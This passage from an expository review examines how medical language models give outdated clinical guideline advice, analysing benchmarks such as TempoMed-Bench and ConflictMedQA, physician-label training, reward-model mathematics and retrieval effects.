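Even with these reservations, the rates are relevant to the cutoff. Most of the recommendations were published well before GPT-5's training ended, yet GPT-5 omitted more than a third of them. It did no better on recommendations whose omission could cause serious harm within hours or days. In a subset of 6,632 such recommendations, GPT-5 followed 61.3% and Llama3-8B 16.7%. The cutoff is one possible reason for a model to omit a recent guideline's advice, but models also omit much advice published years before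 their training ended.

### Current and outdated answers in TempoMed-Bench

TempoMed-Bench, by Guan and colleagues, tests whether models give current or outdated recommendations. Unlike CPGBench, it can show whether a model that misses a recommendation gives the previous version instead.

The researchers started with PubMed Central, a free archive of more than 7.5 million biomedical papers, and kept 23,195 with "guideline" in the title or the article type. A language model checked which of these were guidelines from a professional society and listed earlier versions by the same organisation on the same topic. The researchers then added versions from PubMed's lists of similar articles and ended up with 3,411 "trajectories", each a series of successive versions of one guideline.

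The comparison required the full text of each version, which ruled out many series of guideline versions. One language model looked for recommendations that had changed, and a second checked that both versions addressed the same disease, patients and decision. The second model rejected changes that only added detail or introduced a new subgroup. This left 721 pairs of current and outdated recommendations. The strict rule makes the pairs easy to compare, but it excludes a common type of revision. For example, the CDC's higher ceftriaxone dose for people who weigh 150 kg or more would probably not qualify on its own, because the older guideline had no such group.

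Each pair became one multiple-choice question. In one example, a 45-year-old Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, and signs of diabetes and fatty liver asks whether she is obese. In 2022, the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity defined adult obesity as a BMI of 25 or more, so by that guideline she is not. Its 2024 guideline adds a second measurement, such as waist size, and then an assessment of harm to health, and she is obese according to the answer key. The question includes the society's name and the year 2024. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible but wrong alternatives, and "I don't know".

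Guan and colleagues tested 14 models. They asked each question in three versions, with the options rearranged or relabelled, because an option's position or letter sometimes affects whether a model picks it. The table gives the results for seven of them. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the outdated share of answers that chose either the current or the outdated recommendation.

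| Model | Current (%) | Outdated (%) | Either wrong option (%) | "I don't know" (%) | Invalid answer (%) | Outdated share of current and outdated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 | 9.1 | 14.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 24.4 | 0.1 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.3 | 15.9 | 6.2 | 31.6 | 0.0 | 25.5 |
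| MedGemma-4B | 60.1 | 25.0 | 14.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 31.5 |

GPT-4o has the lowest accuracy in the table, but it answered "I don't know" to more than a third of the questions. When it did choose between the two versions, it picked the outdated one less often than any other model. Someone who wants to avoid outdated advice might reasonably prefer it to MedGemma-4B, which almost never abstained and gave the outdated answer to a quarter of the questions.

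Invalid answers also affect the OpenAI models' scores. In another comparison, the paper reports higher scores on the current recommendations, 79.7% for GPT-5 and 78.1% for GPT-4.1, without explaining the difference. These scores probably exclude invalid and "I don't know" answers, because leaving those out yields almost exactly the same numbers.

Llama-3.1-8B chose the outdated option more often than GPT-5 did, but it also chose wrong options much more often. Of the real treatments and tests it got wrong, about 64% were the outdated recommendation, compared with 84% for GPT-5. The smaller model's errors include more that reflect missing knowledge, while GPT-5 usually rejects the invented alternatives, leaving only the outdated and current recommendations.

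However, some of the options can be judged without having read the guideline. In a question about safety checklists for radiotherapy, the correct answer is the longest option and describes an electronic system with careful risk analysis and regular updates, while one of the wrong options removes human verification and omits risk analysis. If many questions are like this, the scores overstate how much the models know about current guidelines, and the rarity of invented answers is weaker evidence that the models recall the old ones.

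### A gradual decline with no drop at the cutoff

Guan and colleagues grouped the questions by the year of the current guideline, from 2008 to 2026, and marked each model's cutoff on the graph. Average accuracy fell in a roughly straight line as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. The researchers conclude that the cutoff is not the only cause of the decline, and the fall in accuracy in the years before it supports this conclusion.

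Results after the cutoff are harder to interpret. The 721 questions cover 19 years, an average of 38 per year, and only the last few years are later than any given model's cutoff. A moderate drop in accuracy could easily go undetected with so few questions. The models can also answer some of these questions correctly without having been trained on the guideline.

Tan and colleagues noticed the same thing in CPGBench and read 20 replies in which GPT-4o, released in May 2024, agreed with guidelines published after that date. In some cases, the new guideline had only repeated older advice. The American influenza vaccine recommendations for 2024–2025, for instance, include vaccination for everyone aged six months or older, as the 2022–2023 version did. In others, similar advice had already appeared elsewhere. For example, a 2025 guideline recommends that pregnant women who have had weight-loss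 surgery consult their surgical unit about vitamins and minerals, and a 2019 consensus paper contained similar guidance.

They also found agreement on advice that required no medical knowledge, such as encouraging a reluctant person to seek help with gambling. Some of the agreement was not real. One guideline recommends tebentafusp for a cancer of the eye, but GPT-4o mentioned only that "immunotherapy" might be an option. The automatic judge counted this as agreement because tebentafusp is an immunotherapy.

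TempoMed-Bench avoids the first problem, because it includes only recommendations that changed, and it doesn't rely on a judge, which might be lenient. Earlier literature remains a problem, because guideline panels usually adopt a practice after others have argued for it, so the advice often appears before the guideline does. In 2021, two Spanish cancer groups and the country's society of medical oncology reserved "watch and wait", in which doctors monitor a patient instead of operating, for trials and selected patients whose rectal cancer had disappeared after initial treatment. In 2025 they advised doctors to offer it as an option. A model whose training text ended in 2024 could have learned about this approach from studies published in between.

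The gradual decline is compatible with the large jump in the COVID-19 study, because that study compared only models from before and after one revision. With no models in between, even a gradual effect would have looked like a jump. Guan and colleagues compared many guidelines within each model, and those guidelines, like the Cochrane reviews, may differ in ways other than date.

A model's training data cannot include a new recommendation if a panel makes the change unexpectedly after the cutoff and no earlier source gives the same advice. A new dose may be an example. But no study has yet measured how often this happens, and models score too low on guidelines from before the cutoff for the cutoff to explain most of their errors.

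### Asking for the guideline of a particular year

Doctors and researchers sometimes need the old recommendation, for example to judge whether a patient received proper care in 2018. Guan and colleagues tested whether models can provide it by changing only the year in their questions. If the question about the Korean woman refers to the 2022 guideline instead of the 2024 one, the correct answer is that she is not obese.

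Each model's accuracy on these historical questions was 25.4% to 53.9% of its accuracy on the current ones. GPT-5, for example, scored 37.7% on the historical questions and 79.7% on the current ones, a ratio of 47%. The researchers suggest that models may forget older recommendations during training.

A simpler explanation is that the models learned both versions of the guidelines but give little weight to the date. A model whose answers did not depend on the year would answer both versions of a question the same way, so its historical score would equal the rate at which it had previously chosen the outdated option. According to the published figures, these scores would range from about 17% for GPT-4o to 51% for Llama-3.2-3B, close to the range the researchers observed. Low historical scores therefore do not show that the models have lost any information.

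GPT-5's answers did depend somewhat on the year in the question. Excluding invalid and "I don't know" answers, it chose the outdated option for about 17% of the current questions and 37.7% of the historical ones, where the earlier year made that option correct. GPT-4.1's share rose less, from about 19% to 27.4%. Even GPT-5 answered most of the historical questions incorrectly, although they named both the organisation and the year.

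A second test measures whether a model's answers change in the year the recommendation did. The researchers took guidelines with exactly two versions and turned each version's recommendation into a statement. They asked the model whether it agreed with each statement according to the latest guideline "on or before" a given year, for every year from 2000 to 2026, which makes 54 questions per pair. The model should accept the old statement and reject the new one until the year of the revision, then do the reverse.

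GPT-5 produced this pattern for 3.64% of the pairs, GPT-4.1 for 1.82%, and the other three models for none. The paper does not give the number of pairs, but every percentage it reports is a multiple of 1/55, which suggests a sample of 55. If so, GPT-5 would have succeeded on two pairs and GPT-4.1 on one, which is far too few to rank the models.

The test is also very demanding. A model that answered each question correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 54 right for only about 6% of the pairs. The paper does not specify how many deviations from the expected pattern it allowed. That pattern is also questionable in the early years. One question asks about lung cancer screening advice from a Chinese expert group as of 2000, although all the outdated guidelines in the benchmark date from 2001 or later. A well-informed model should reject the old statement for years when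 no guideline yet existed, but the scoring counts agreement as correct.

The models failed in different ways. MedGemma-4B agreed with both the old and new statements in every year for 52.7% of the pairs, which looks like a general tendency to agree. For 21.8% of the pairs, GPT-4.1 accepted the new statement and rejected the old one regardless of the year. GPT-5's answers fitted none of the patterns the researchers had defined for 78.2% of the pairs, and they often changed between neighbouring years for no apparent reason.

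Always choosing the latest version is the least harmful of these errors for someone who wants current advice. But the results also cast doubt on whether adding today's date to the question, or asking for the guideline "as of 2026", would prevent outdated answers. A model that makes little use of the year in questions about the past may not use it much better in questions about the present.

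## Doctors' replies and ratings as training labels

A model trained on answers that doctors wrote or preferred can learn habits that don't yet reflect the current guideline. The best-documented example comes from a hospital that wanted help with its doctors' inboxes.

### Half a million replies from one medical centre

In *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* (2024), Liu, McCoy and colleagues set out to build a model that drafts replies for primary-care doctors to edit and send. They took 499,794 patient messages, each with its reply, from the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, where most of the team worked. The exchanges dated from January 2022 to early March 2023, and nearly 3,000 doctors and other staff had written the replies.

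The researchers started with LLaMA-65B, an open model with 65 billion parameters, and trained it to follow instructions using examples generated by GPT-4. They then trained one version, CLAIR-Short, on the hospital's replies alone, and another, CLAIR-Long, on the same replies plus 5,000 questions and answers from an online consultation site. GPT-3.5 had first rewritten the site's answers, which came from doctors, to be longer and more sympathetic. Both versions were trained to imitate the replies they were given, without preference labels.

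For the test, a primary-care doctor picked ten messages from the first week of March 2023 and reworded them. Four other primary-care doctors then rated seven replies to each message for empathy, responsiveness, accuracy and usefulness as a template, without knowing who or what had written each reply. Three replies came from CLAIR-Short and one each from CLAIR-Long, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT with GPT-4 and the real doctor.

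In one message, a patient about to visit Mexico asked for pills in case of diarrhoea. One of the generated drafts suggested the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. Liu and colleagues present this as an example of how training on local or older data can keep outdated guidance in use. They cite the 2024 edition of the Yellow Book, the CDC's handbook of travel medicine, which recommends azithromycin "as an alternative to fluoroquinolones", the family of antibiotics that includes ciprofloxacin.

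When the researchers went back to the training messages, they found several possible reasons for the draft. Some doctors had recommended an antibiotic that the guideline did not. Some patients had asked for a particular drug because they had taken it before or were allergic to azithromycin. The researchers did not count how many replies fit each explanation. They also do not specify which model wrote the draft, although only the two CLAIR models were trained on those replies.

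The allergy explanation differs from the others because a doctor who gives ciprofloxacin to someone allergic to azithromycin is practising good medicine. A model that imitates the reply may learn the prescription without the reason for it, particularly if the allergy appears in the patient's record and not in the message. Training on doctors' replies can therefore lead a model away from a guideline even when every doctor has followed it.

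The ciprofloxacin recommendation had also probably not been superseded. Connor and Leung still list the drug as a treatment in *Travelers' Diarrhea*, a chapter of the 2026 Yellow Book. They put azithromycin first for Southeast Asia and other places where doctors suspect resistant bacteria, and prefer it for severe or feverish illness, but they list both drugs for moderate diarrhoea. They also warn about fluoroquinolones such as ciprofloxacin, whose possible harms include torn tendons, so ciprofloxacin for a trip to Mexico looks more like a second-best choice than an obsolete one.

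The real doctor who replied to the same message chose azithromycin. The hospital's staff evidently made different choices, and a model that imitates all the staff learns a mix of them.

In a second example from the study, by contrast, the doctor's reply was more current than ChatGPT's. A patient who had just tested positive for COVID-19 asked what else to do, and the doctor asked when the symptoms had started, because this would determine whether the patient could take the antiviral drug Paxlovid. ChatGPT's drafts did not mention Paxlovid. The drug had been available since December 2021, and Liu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT missed it because its information ended in September 2021. Both examples are illustrations from a set of ten messages, so they do not show how often either problem occurs.

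### How ratings become a reward

A model trained to imitate doctors' replies will tend to give outdated advice about as often as the doctors do. Training on preference labels can amplify a majority view, by an amount that can be calculated using the standard mathematics of reward training.

Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking items by pairwise contests. It gives each answer a score, or reward, r, and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

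P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

The odds in favour of A are therefore exp(r_A − r_B), which depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If 80% of raters prefer A, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. The reward model learns to give scores whose gaps fit the labels.

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Without the penalty, training can drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Suppose the model can give only two answers, the old advice with probability p and the new advice with probability 1 − p, and that the old advice had probability p₀ before this training. Training then maximises

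p·r_old + (1 − p)·r_new − β[p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

The first two terms are the average reward. The bracket, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals p₀ and grows as the two move apart, and β sets how much that counts. At the maximum the derivative with respect to p is zero, which gives

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp[(r_old − r_new)/β]

The final odds equal the starting odds multiplied by exp(reward gap / β). The same relation holds between any two answers when the model has many to choose from, and for DPO, which has the same optimum.

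In an invented example, a model gives the old advice 70% of the time and the new advice 30% before reward training, so the odds of the old advice are 7 to 3. If raters prefer the old advice 80 to 20, at β = 1 the odds become 7/3 × 4, or about 9.3 to 1, and the model gives the old advice 90% of the time. If they prefer the new advice 80 to 20, the odds become 7/3 ÷ 4, or about 0.58 to 1, and the model still gives the old advice 37% of the time. The table shows how often it gives the old advice at other values of β.

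| β | Old advice if raters favour the old 80 to 20 (%) | Old advice if raters favour the new 80 to 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.4 | 53.8 |
| 1 | 90.3 | 36.8 |
| 0.5 | 97.4 | 12.7 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9 | under 0.1 |

The weaker the penalty, the more the raters' preferences outweigh the old text in pre-training. At β = 2, the old advice remains the more common answer even though four in five raters reject it. At β = 0.1, a majority of just 55% in favor of the old advice raises how often the model gives it from 70% to about 95%. The same majority would raise it from 30% to 76% in a model that had mostly learned the revision. Developers often set β well below 1, although its effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

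Labels also accumulate over time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that nine in ten raters preferred the old answer before a revision and only one in ten did afterwards, and that three-quarters of the labels come from before. 70% of the pooled labels then favour the old answer. The reward model is trained without the labels' dates, so it learns a preference that few current raters hold.

These calculations assume that the reward model captures the raters' preferences exactly, that training reaches the optimum and that the two answers differ only in their advice. Real answers differ in many other ways that affect their ratings. Of the 20 highest-rated replies in the study by Liu and colleagues, 12 came from ChatGPT and one from a real doctor. Raters criticised one real reply for lacking empathy and being too simple to use as a template. A long, kind answer with an outdated dose could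 easily get a higher rating than a short one with the right dose, even from a rater who knows about the revision but doesn't check the number.

### How long doctors keep an overturned practice

Records of clinical practice suggest that most doctors take longer than a few months to abandon practices that research has overturned, so their labels may still favour the old advice for some time after a guideline changes.

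The best-studied case is tight control of blood sugar in intensive care, which the NICE-SUGAR trial found in 2009 to increase deaths. *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) examined records of 353,464 patients admitted to 113 American intensive-care units from 2001 to 2012. Before the first Leuven trial appeared to show a benefit, 17.2% of admissions had tightly controlled blood sugar. Afterwards the proportion grew slowly, by 1.7% of its value each quarter. It did not change after NICE-SUGAR, and the researchers conclude that there was "little to no deadoption" of the practice.

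But the records do not show what blood-sugar levels the doctors were aiming for. Niven and colleagues classified each patient by the most extreme blood-sugar reading on the first day, and some patients will have a reading of 80 to 110 mg per decilitre without any insulin. The 17.2% from before the first trial probably includes many such patients. Dangerously low readings became 22.4% less common immediately after NICE-SUGAR, so some doctors probably did relax their targets. The data also end less than four years after the trial.

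Doctors had official reasons to believe in tight control. *Quantity Over Quality* reports that an American programme to improve surgical care made it a measure of hospital quality, and that two specialist societies recommended it for critically ill patients in 2007 and 2008. The paper also reports that the American College of Physicians advised against it in 2011, two years after the trial. A doctor who trained around 2008 could have learned tight control both as a guideline and as a standard for judging hospitals.

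*The slow de‐implementation of non‐evidence‐based treatments in low back pain hospital care* uses Dutch hospital records from 1991 to 2018 to track five treatments that evidence and guidelines no longer supported. Use of three fell by more than 84%, but this took 18 years for bed rest for ordinary back pain, 17 for disc surgery for a narrowed spinal canal and 19 for spinal fusion. Invasive pain treatment and bed rest for a slipped disc had not fallen that far by 2018. Spinal fusion and invasive pain treatment became more common at first.

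Slowness to change can also protect patients. According to *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand*, intensive-care units in those countries never adopted tight glucose control, although it was recommended at the time. Their usual practice closely matched the conventional treatment in the NICE-SUGAR trial, which had fewer deaths than tight control. A model trained in 2008 on these doctors' ratings would have given better advice than the guidelines.

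All this evidence concerns how doctors treat patients, which is a different task from rating two paragraphs on a screen. *Nationwide guideline implementation*, a qualitative study of organisations that issue guidelines, lists established routines, cognitive dissonance, fear of harming patients and lost revenue among the barriers to dropping an old practice. Lost revenue would hardly affect a rater, but routine and dissonance might, because a doctor who has given the same dose for ten years may find an answer recommending it more natural. But a rater also has time to look something up, which a doctor at a bedside often lacks, so fewer raters may prefer old advice than hospital records suggest.

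### Criteria written or revised by doctors

Many developers now ask doctors to write or revise rubrics, rather than only choose between two answers. A rubric lists the criteria that a good answer to a particular question should meet, and a language model checks each answer against it. A prominent example is OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), which has 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria for each. HealthBench is a test, but its criteria can also be used for training.

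In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) began by giving GPT-5.1 the criteria for 3,000 of the HealthBench questions, along with a clinician's ideal answer to each, and having it write 9,000 example answers. They then fine-tuned a small Qwen model on these examples. Its score on the 3,000 questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on the other 2,000 showed no lasting improvement. The researchers conclude that the model had memorised the criteria. If so, a criterion that rewards an outdated dose could teach the model that dose, and correcting the criterion later would not change models already trained.

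For their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues collected 7,034 medical questions from public datasets, each with two answers and a label showing which one an ordinary user had preferred. Three physicians relabelled every pair. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance. On average, any two physicians therefore agreed about 70% of the time, whereas the physicians matched the original users only 60% to 64% of the time. The physicians seemed to share a professional standard, though a fairly loose one.

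GPT-5.1 then drafted 7 to 20 criteria per question. The published prompt contains the question, the two answers and the physicians' preference, but no guideline or date. One physician suggested changes to the draft and another checked the result. If they disagreed, the criteria went back for another round. About three-quarters of the criteria sets passed in the first round.

The 111 physicians spent 632 hours on this work, or about 5.4 minutes per question. If that figure includes the relabelling, they made at least five judgements per question in that time. A minute or so is enough for a doctor to spot a dangerous omission, but hardly enough to check whether a medical society has recently revised its recommendation.

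The team also distilled the criteria into 119 general principles, which GPT-5.1 used to write criteria for 16,872 more questions without a physician checking each one. The published examples of these principles include conveying urgency calmly and admitting what a doctor can't judge without an examination. Advice of this kind goes out of date slowly. But when GPT-5.1 turns a principle about medication safety into criteria for one drug, it may rely on what it learned about the guideline in training, which could include an old version.

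*MedRealMM* (2026) draws new criteria more directly from old replies. A language model drafted the criteria from doctors' original replies in consultations on JD Health, a Chinese online service. Physicians then revised the drafts over several rounds, removing or rewriting criteria that followed the original reply too closely. If the original doctor had prescribed an outdated drug, that drug could enter the first draft, and a reviewer would have to notice it.

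In the most careful of these procedures, different clinicians write the criteria and check the evidence for them. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) relied on 14 clinicians from Chinese hospitals. Seven wrote the criteria, and three audited the evidence behind them and whether it applied. The clinicians also declared any ties to organisations that develop guidelines. When a guideline changes, a developer can find and recheck the criteria that cite it. If a rater only picks the better of two answers, the developer can't tell whether that choice depended on the guideline, because the rater may have been thinking of the dose, the tone or the length.

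*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes training clinical recommendation systems on doctors' overrides. When a doctor overrides a recommendation, the scheme treats the doctor's choice as the preferred answer and the system's as the rejected one. It updates the reward model every month as patient outcomes come in. It also estimates each doctor's capability, starting from credentials, years of experience and specialty, but these don't show whether the doctor has read the latest guideline revision.

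If a system recommends 500 mg of ceftriaxone for gonorrhoea and a doctor orders 250 mg out of habit, training on that override pushes the system towards the old dose. Outcome data could correct this in principle, but resistance to ceftriaxone was still rare when the CDC doubled the dose, so most patients would probably have recovered on either. For a revision like this, monthly outcome data might take a very long time to reveal the mistake.

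### Correcting the labels

No published study appears to have relabelled medical comparisons after a guideline changed, or to have compared the ratings of doctors trained before and after a revision. The claim that outdated raters produce outdated models is therefore an inference from how training works rather than a measured effect. Researchers could test it directly at fairly low cost by writing pairs of answers that differ only in a revised dose, collecting preferences from doctors who qualified before and after the change, and training a separate reward model on each group's choices.

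Experiments on other kinds of label error show that the last part of the argument is sound. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) examines MedCalc-Bench, a collection of about 11,000 questions that ask a model to calculate a medical score from a patient's notes. Its creators had used GPT-4 to extract the facts needed for the answers. Ye and colleagues recomputed many of the answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, and estimated that at least 27% of the test labels were wrong or belonged to questions with no computable answer. Physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed cases, and their answers agreed with the new labels in 37 and with the original labels in 10.

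The researchers then trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 4,593 cases, rewarding one for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones. On the 50 physician-checked cases, both copies scored 28% before training. Late in training, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4% and the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9%. On a larger set of 887 cases, graded against the new labels, they scored 62.6% and 71.4%, respectively. On other medical tests, the gap was about one percentage point.

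Machine errors caused these wrong labels, not guideline changes, and the 50 cases overstate the typical effect because the team chose them for their disagreement. Still, only the labels differed between the two copies. The narrowing gap also suggests that outdated labels might mainly affect a model's answers to the questions they concern. A model could then learn an old dose for one drug from its raters with almost no change in its overall medical score.

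However, expert raters can correct old text as well as repeat it. A rater who knows about the revision and marks the old dose as worse trains the model away from that dose. In the invented example above, such raters cut the old advice from 70% to 37% at β = 1. The Vanderbilt doctor who asked about Paxlovid supplied knowledge that ChatGPT lacked.

Lyu and colleagues found some evidence that physicians can improve training criteria drafted by a language model. They trained a small Qwen model on criteria drafted by GPT-5.1 and another copy on physicians' revisions of the same criteria. The copy trained on the revisions scored higher on HealthBench (51.0% versus 46.9%) and medical reasoning (46.1% versus 39.2%), but lower on safety and ethics (81.7% versus 85.3%). None of these tests isolates recommendations that had changed, so the gains may come entirely from clearer wording or better judgement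 about urgency rather than from correcting outdated advice.

Whether raters correct or repeat an old recommendation probably depends a good deal on their working conditions. The physicians who checked the cases for Ye and colleagues could consult guidelines as they worked and decline to answer when the notes were insufficient. Doctors who rate from memory can supply only what they last learned. If developers recorded the date of each label and the guideline version behind it, they could recheck only the affected labels after a revision.

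## HIV and diabetes recommendations, and training a model to reject altered ones

A developer can take the labels for preference training from a guideline instead of from doctors' ratings, with the current recommendation as the preferred answer and a conflicting version as the rejected one. Wu and colleagues trained three small models this way. They first measured how well seven models, without extra training, could tell current recommendations on HIV and diabetes from altered copies.

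### 195 recommendations and their altered copies

The researchers collected 195 recommendations that were current in February 2025, of which 129 covered infectious disease and 66 covered chronic disease. For each one they wrote an altered version that was meant to be incompatible with it and imitated how real guidelines change. They changed the strength of the advice in 53 recommendations (for example, from "may consider" to "should recommend"), the treatment in 46, a diagnostic threshold in 42, the way of delivering or monitoring care in 32, and the group of patients in 22. In one altered version, clinicians read a test after 30 minutes instead of 20.

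Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B then wrote 11 patient scenarios for each of the 390 texts. One scenario is neutral, and each of the other ten adds a social circumstance or a bias that might sway a clinician, such as a patient's finances, a self-diagnosis or a belief that everyone agrees. This gave 4,290 scenarios (195 × 2 × 11), half with current advice and half with altered advice. The tested model had to endorse or reject the advice in each.

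In the first version of the study, released in May 2025, Wu and colleagues called the test DriftMedQA and described recommendations as "pseudo-outdated". In the version published that November, they renamed the test ConflictMedQA and used the word "incorrect" instead, which fits invented advice better.

Two of the measures are simple shares. Let a be the share of the 2,145 current scenarios in which the model endorses the advice, and r the share of the 2,145 altered scenarios in which it rejects the advice. The overall score is their average, (a + r)/2. A model that always agrees has a = 1 and r = 0, so it scores 0.5. One that always refuses also scores 0.5, and so, on average, does one that flips a coin. Since 1 − r is the share of altered advice that the model accepts, the overall score can also be written as

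(a + r)/2 = 1/2 + [a − (1 − r)]/2

It exceeds 0.5 only to the extent that the model accepts current advice more often than altered advice. The last measure, the contradiction ratio described earlier, is the share of pairs in which the model endorses both versions, out of all pairs in which it endorses at least one.

### Models that agree and models that refuse

The table shows the published scores for five of the seven models and scores for two baselines that ignore the question. Where the paper's text doesn't give a model's endorsement score, the table shows the highest it could be, given that the model's average was no higher than the third-best average, 0.60.

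| Answerer | Endorses current advice | Rejects altered advice | Accepts altered advice | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.395 | 0.605 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.92 | 0.278 | 0.722 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3-8B | at most 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.37 | at most 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-27B | at most 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.32 | at most 0.60 |
| Ministral-8B | at most 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | at most 0.60 |
| Always agrees | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
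| Always refuses | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

GPT-4o accepted 60.5% of the altered advice, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 72.2%. Testing them only on current advice would miss this problem, because both models do very well on it. GPT-4o's acceptance rates for current and altered advice add up to 150.5%, so it must have accepted both versions in at least 50.5% of the matching scenarios. For Qwen2.5-72B the minimum is 64%.

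Ministral-8B rejected altered advice most often, but it also rejected at least six in ten of the current recommendations. Its score of 0.80 is weak evidence that it knows the guidelines, because a model that tended to reject any advice would score about the same. GPT-4o had the best average, but it scored only 0.15 higher than a model that always agrees would. Its lead over Llama-3.3-70B (0.61) is also less certain than it would be if the 4,290 scenarios were independent, because 11 were written from each recommendation.

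The contradiction ratio has a similar weakness, because a model that seldom agrees will seldom endorse both versions. Ministral-8B had the lowest ratio, 0.34, followed by Gemma-2-27B at 0.39. But 0.34 is high for a model that agreed so rarely. If it accepted 40% of the current advice and 20% of the altered advice, and its two answers were independent, it would endorse both versions in 8% of pairs and at least one in 52%, a ratio of only 0.15. Its answers to the two versions were evidently correlated. It seems to have responded mostly to what the versions share, such as the disease and the patient, and much less to the detail that differs.

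Larger models did not contradict themselves less. Qwen2.5-72B had higher contradiction ratios than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in most categories, and Llama-3.3-70B did no better than Llama-3-8B. Across the seven models, the ratio was highest for changes in care delivery (0.55 on average) and treatment (0.53). Contradictions about treatment are more worrying because the patient may get the wrong drug.

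### Readiness to agree or memory of old guidance

Wu and colleagues present these results as evidence that models have difficulty rejecting outdated recommendations. But a model may accept an invented recommendation for reasons unrelated to outdated training data. It may not have learned that clinicians should read the test after 20 minutes, may fail to detect the change to 30, or may tend to accept plausible medical text.

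A few altered versions may match real older guidance by accident. In one of the paper's examples, a fasting glucose threshold changes from 100–110 to 110–125 mg per decilitre. The American Diabetes Association used 110 as the lower limit of impaired fasting glucose until 2003, so a model could have learned that figure from old text. The scores do not separate such pairs from those with no historical counterpart. Comparing the two groups would show how much memory contributes to the scores.

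Some apparent contradictions may also be reasonable answers. Another of the paper's examples changes "adults aged <60 years" to "adults aged <70 years". If the scenario describes a patient of 50, both versions lead to the same treatment, so a clinician could consistently endorse both. The same applies to some changes in strength, because a doctor who "should" recommend a drug and one who "may consider" it can both prescribe it. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) is stricter and keeps a difference between two editions of a guideline only if clinicians following each edition would make different concrete decisions, such as ordering another test or prescribing another dose.

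The added biases also make agreement harder to interpret. In ten of every eleven scenarios, a model that endorses altered advice may be doing so because of the patient's conviction or a supposed consensus. The 390 neutral scenarios better test whether it endorses altered advice without that pressure.

The form of the question probably matters a great deal. TempoMed-Bench shows a model the current and outdated recommendations side by side, and GPT-4o picked the outdated one in only 7.6% of its answers, though it could also reply "I don't know" and often did. DriftMedQA shows one version at a time, and GPT-4o accepted 60.5% of the altered ones. The two tests cover different recommendations, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the size of the gap suggests that a model can often prefer the right version when it sees both and still approve the wrong one when it sees only that. This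 matters in practice because patients and doctors usually ask about one treatment at a time.

The year-by-year agreement test by Guan and colleagues avoids the problem of invented versions. MedGemma-4B accepted both versions in every year for 52.7% of the pairs. The rate was 14.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 9.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, 5.5% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5. A single "no" among 54 answers removes a pair from this count, so the figures understate how often the models accept both versions at some point. Memory alone cannot explain agreement in every year. A recommendation from 2024 could not have been learned as the guidance of 2005, so a model that accepts it for 2005 is either not using the year or tends to agree regardless of the question.

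Some small models therefore do tend strongly to accept both versions, and the tendency is apparently weaker in the newest model that Guan and colleagues tested. It makes outdated advice more dangerous, because a user who suggests an old treatment may get confirmation from a model that would have recommended the new one if asked an open question. DriftMedQA scores do not measure how often models recall an old treatment unprompted.

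### Why retrieval alone could make matters worse

Wu and colleagues tested their retrieval system with six of the seven models, all except Qwen2.5-72B. It found the right one of the 195 current recommendations 92% of the time, so the models usually had the correct advice to check against. With retrieval, all six models endorsed current advice more often, but Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B rejected altered advice less often. Llama-3-8B's contradiction ratio rose from 0.45 to 0.70, and Ministral-8B's from 0.34 to 0.40.

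The prompts were otherwise identical, so the added passages must have caused the change. The researchers suggest that a passage can encourage a model to affirm flawed advice when the detail that invalidates the advice does not stand out. For example, if a scenario proposes reading the test after 30 minutes instead of the correct 20, the search returns a passage about the same test for the same purpose, and only one number differs. A model that compares every detail will reject the advice, but one that judges by overall resemblance will treat the passage as support and agree with both the correct and the altered advice more confidently than it did without the passage.

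This explanation fits the pattern of more agreement on both sides, but Wu and colleagues did not test it. They could do so by replacing the retrieved passage with a current recommendation on an unrelated subject. If agreement with altered advice still rose, the presence of official-looking text would be enough to explain the rise. If agreement rose only with the matching passage, that passage's resemblance to the altered advice would be the more likely cause.

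A larger store may also contain documents that contradict one another. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) tests the effect of this using research abstracts from different years and questions taken from the headings of Australian medicine leaflets. Contradictions between very similar abstracts made the models' answers less accurate and less consistent. The paper concludes that similarity alone is not a good enough criterion for choosing medical documents.

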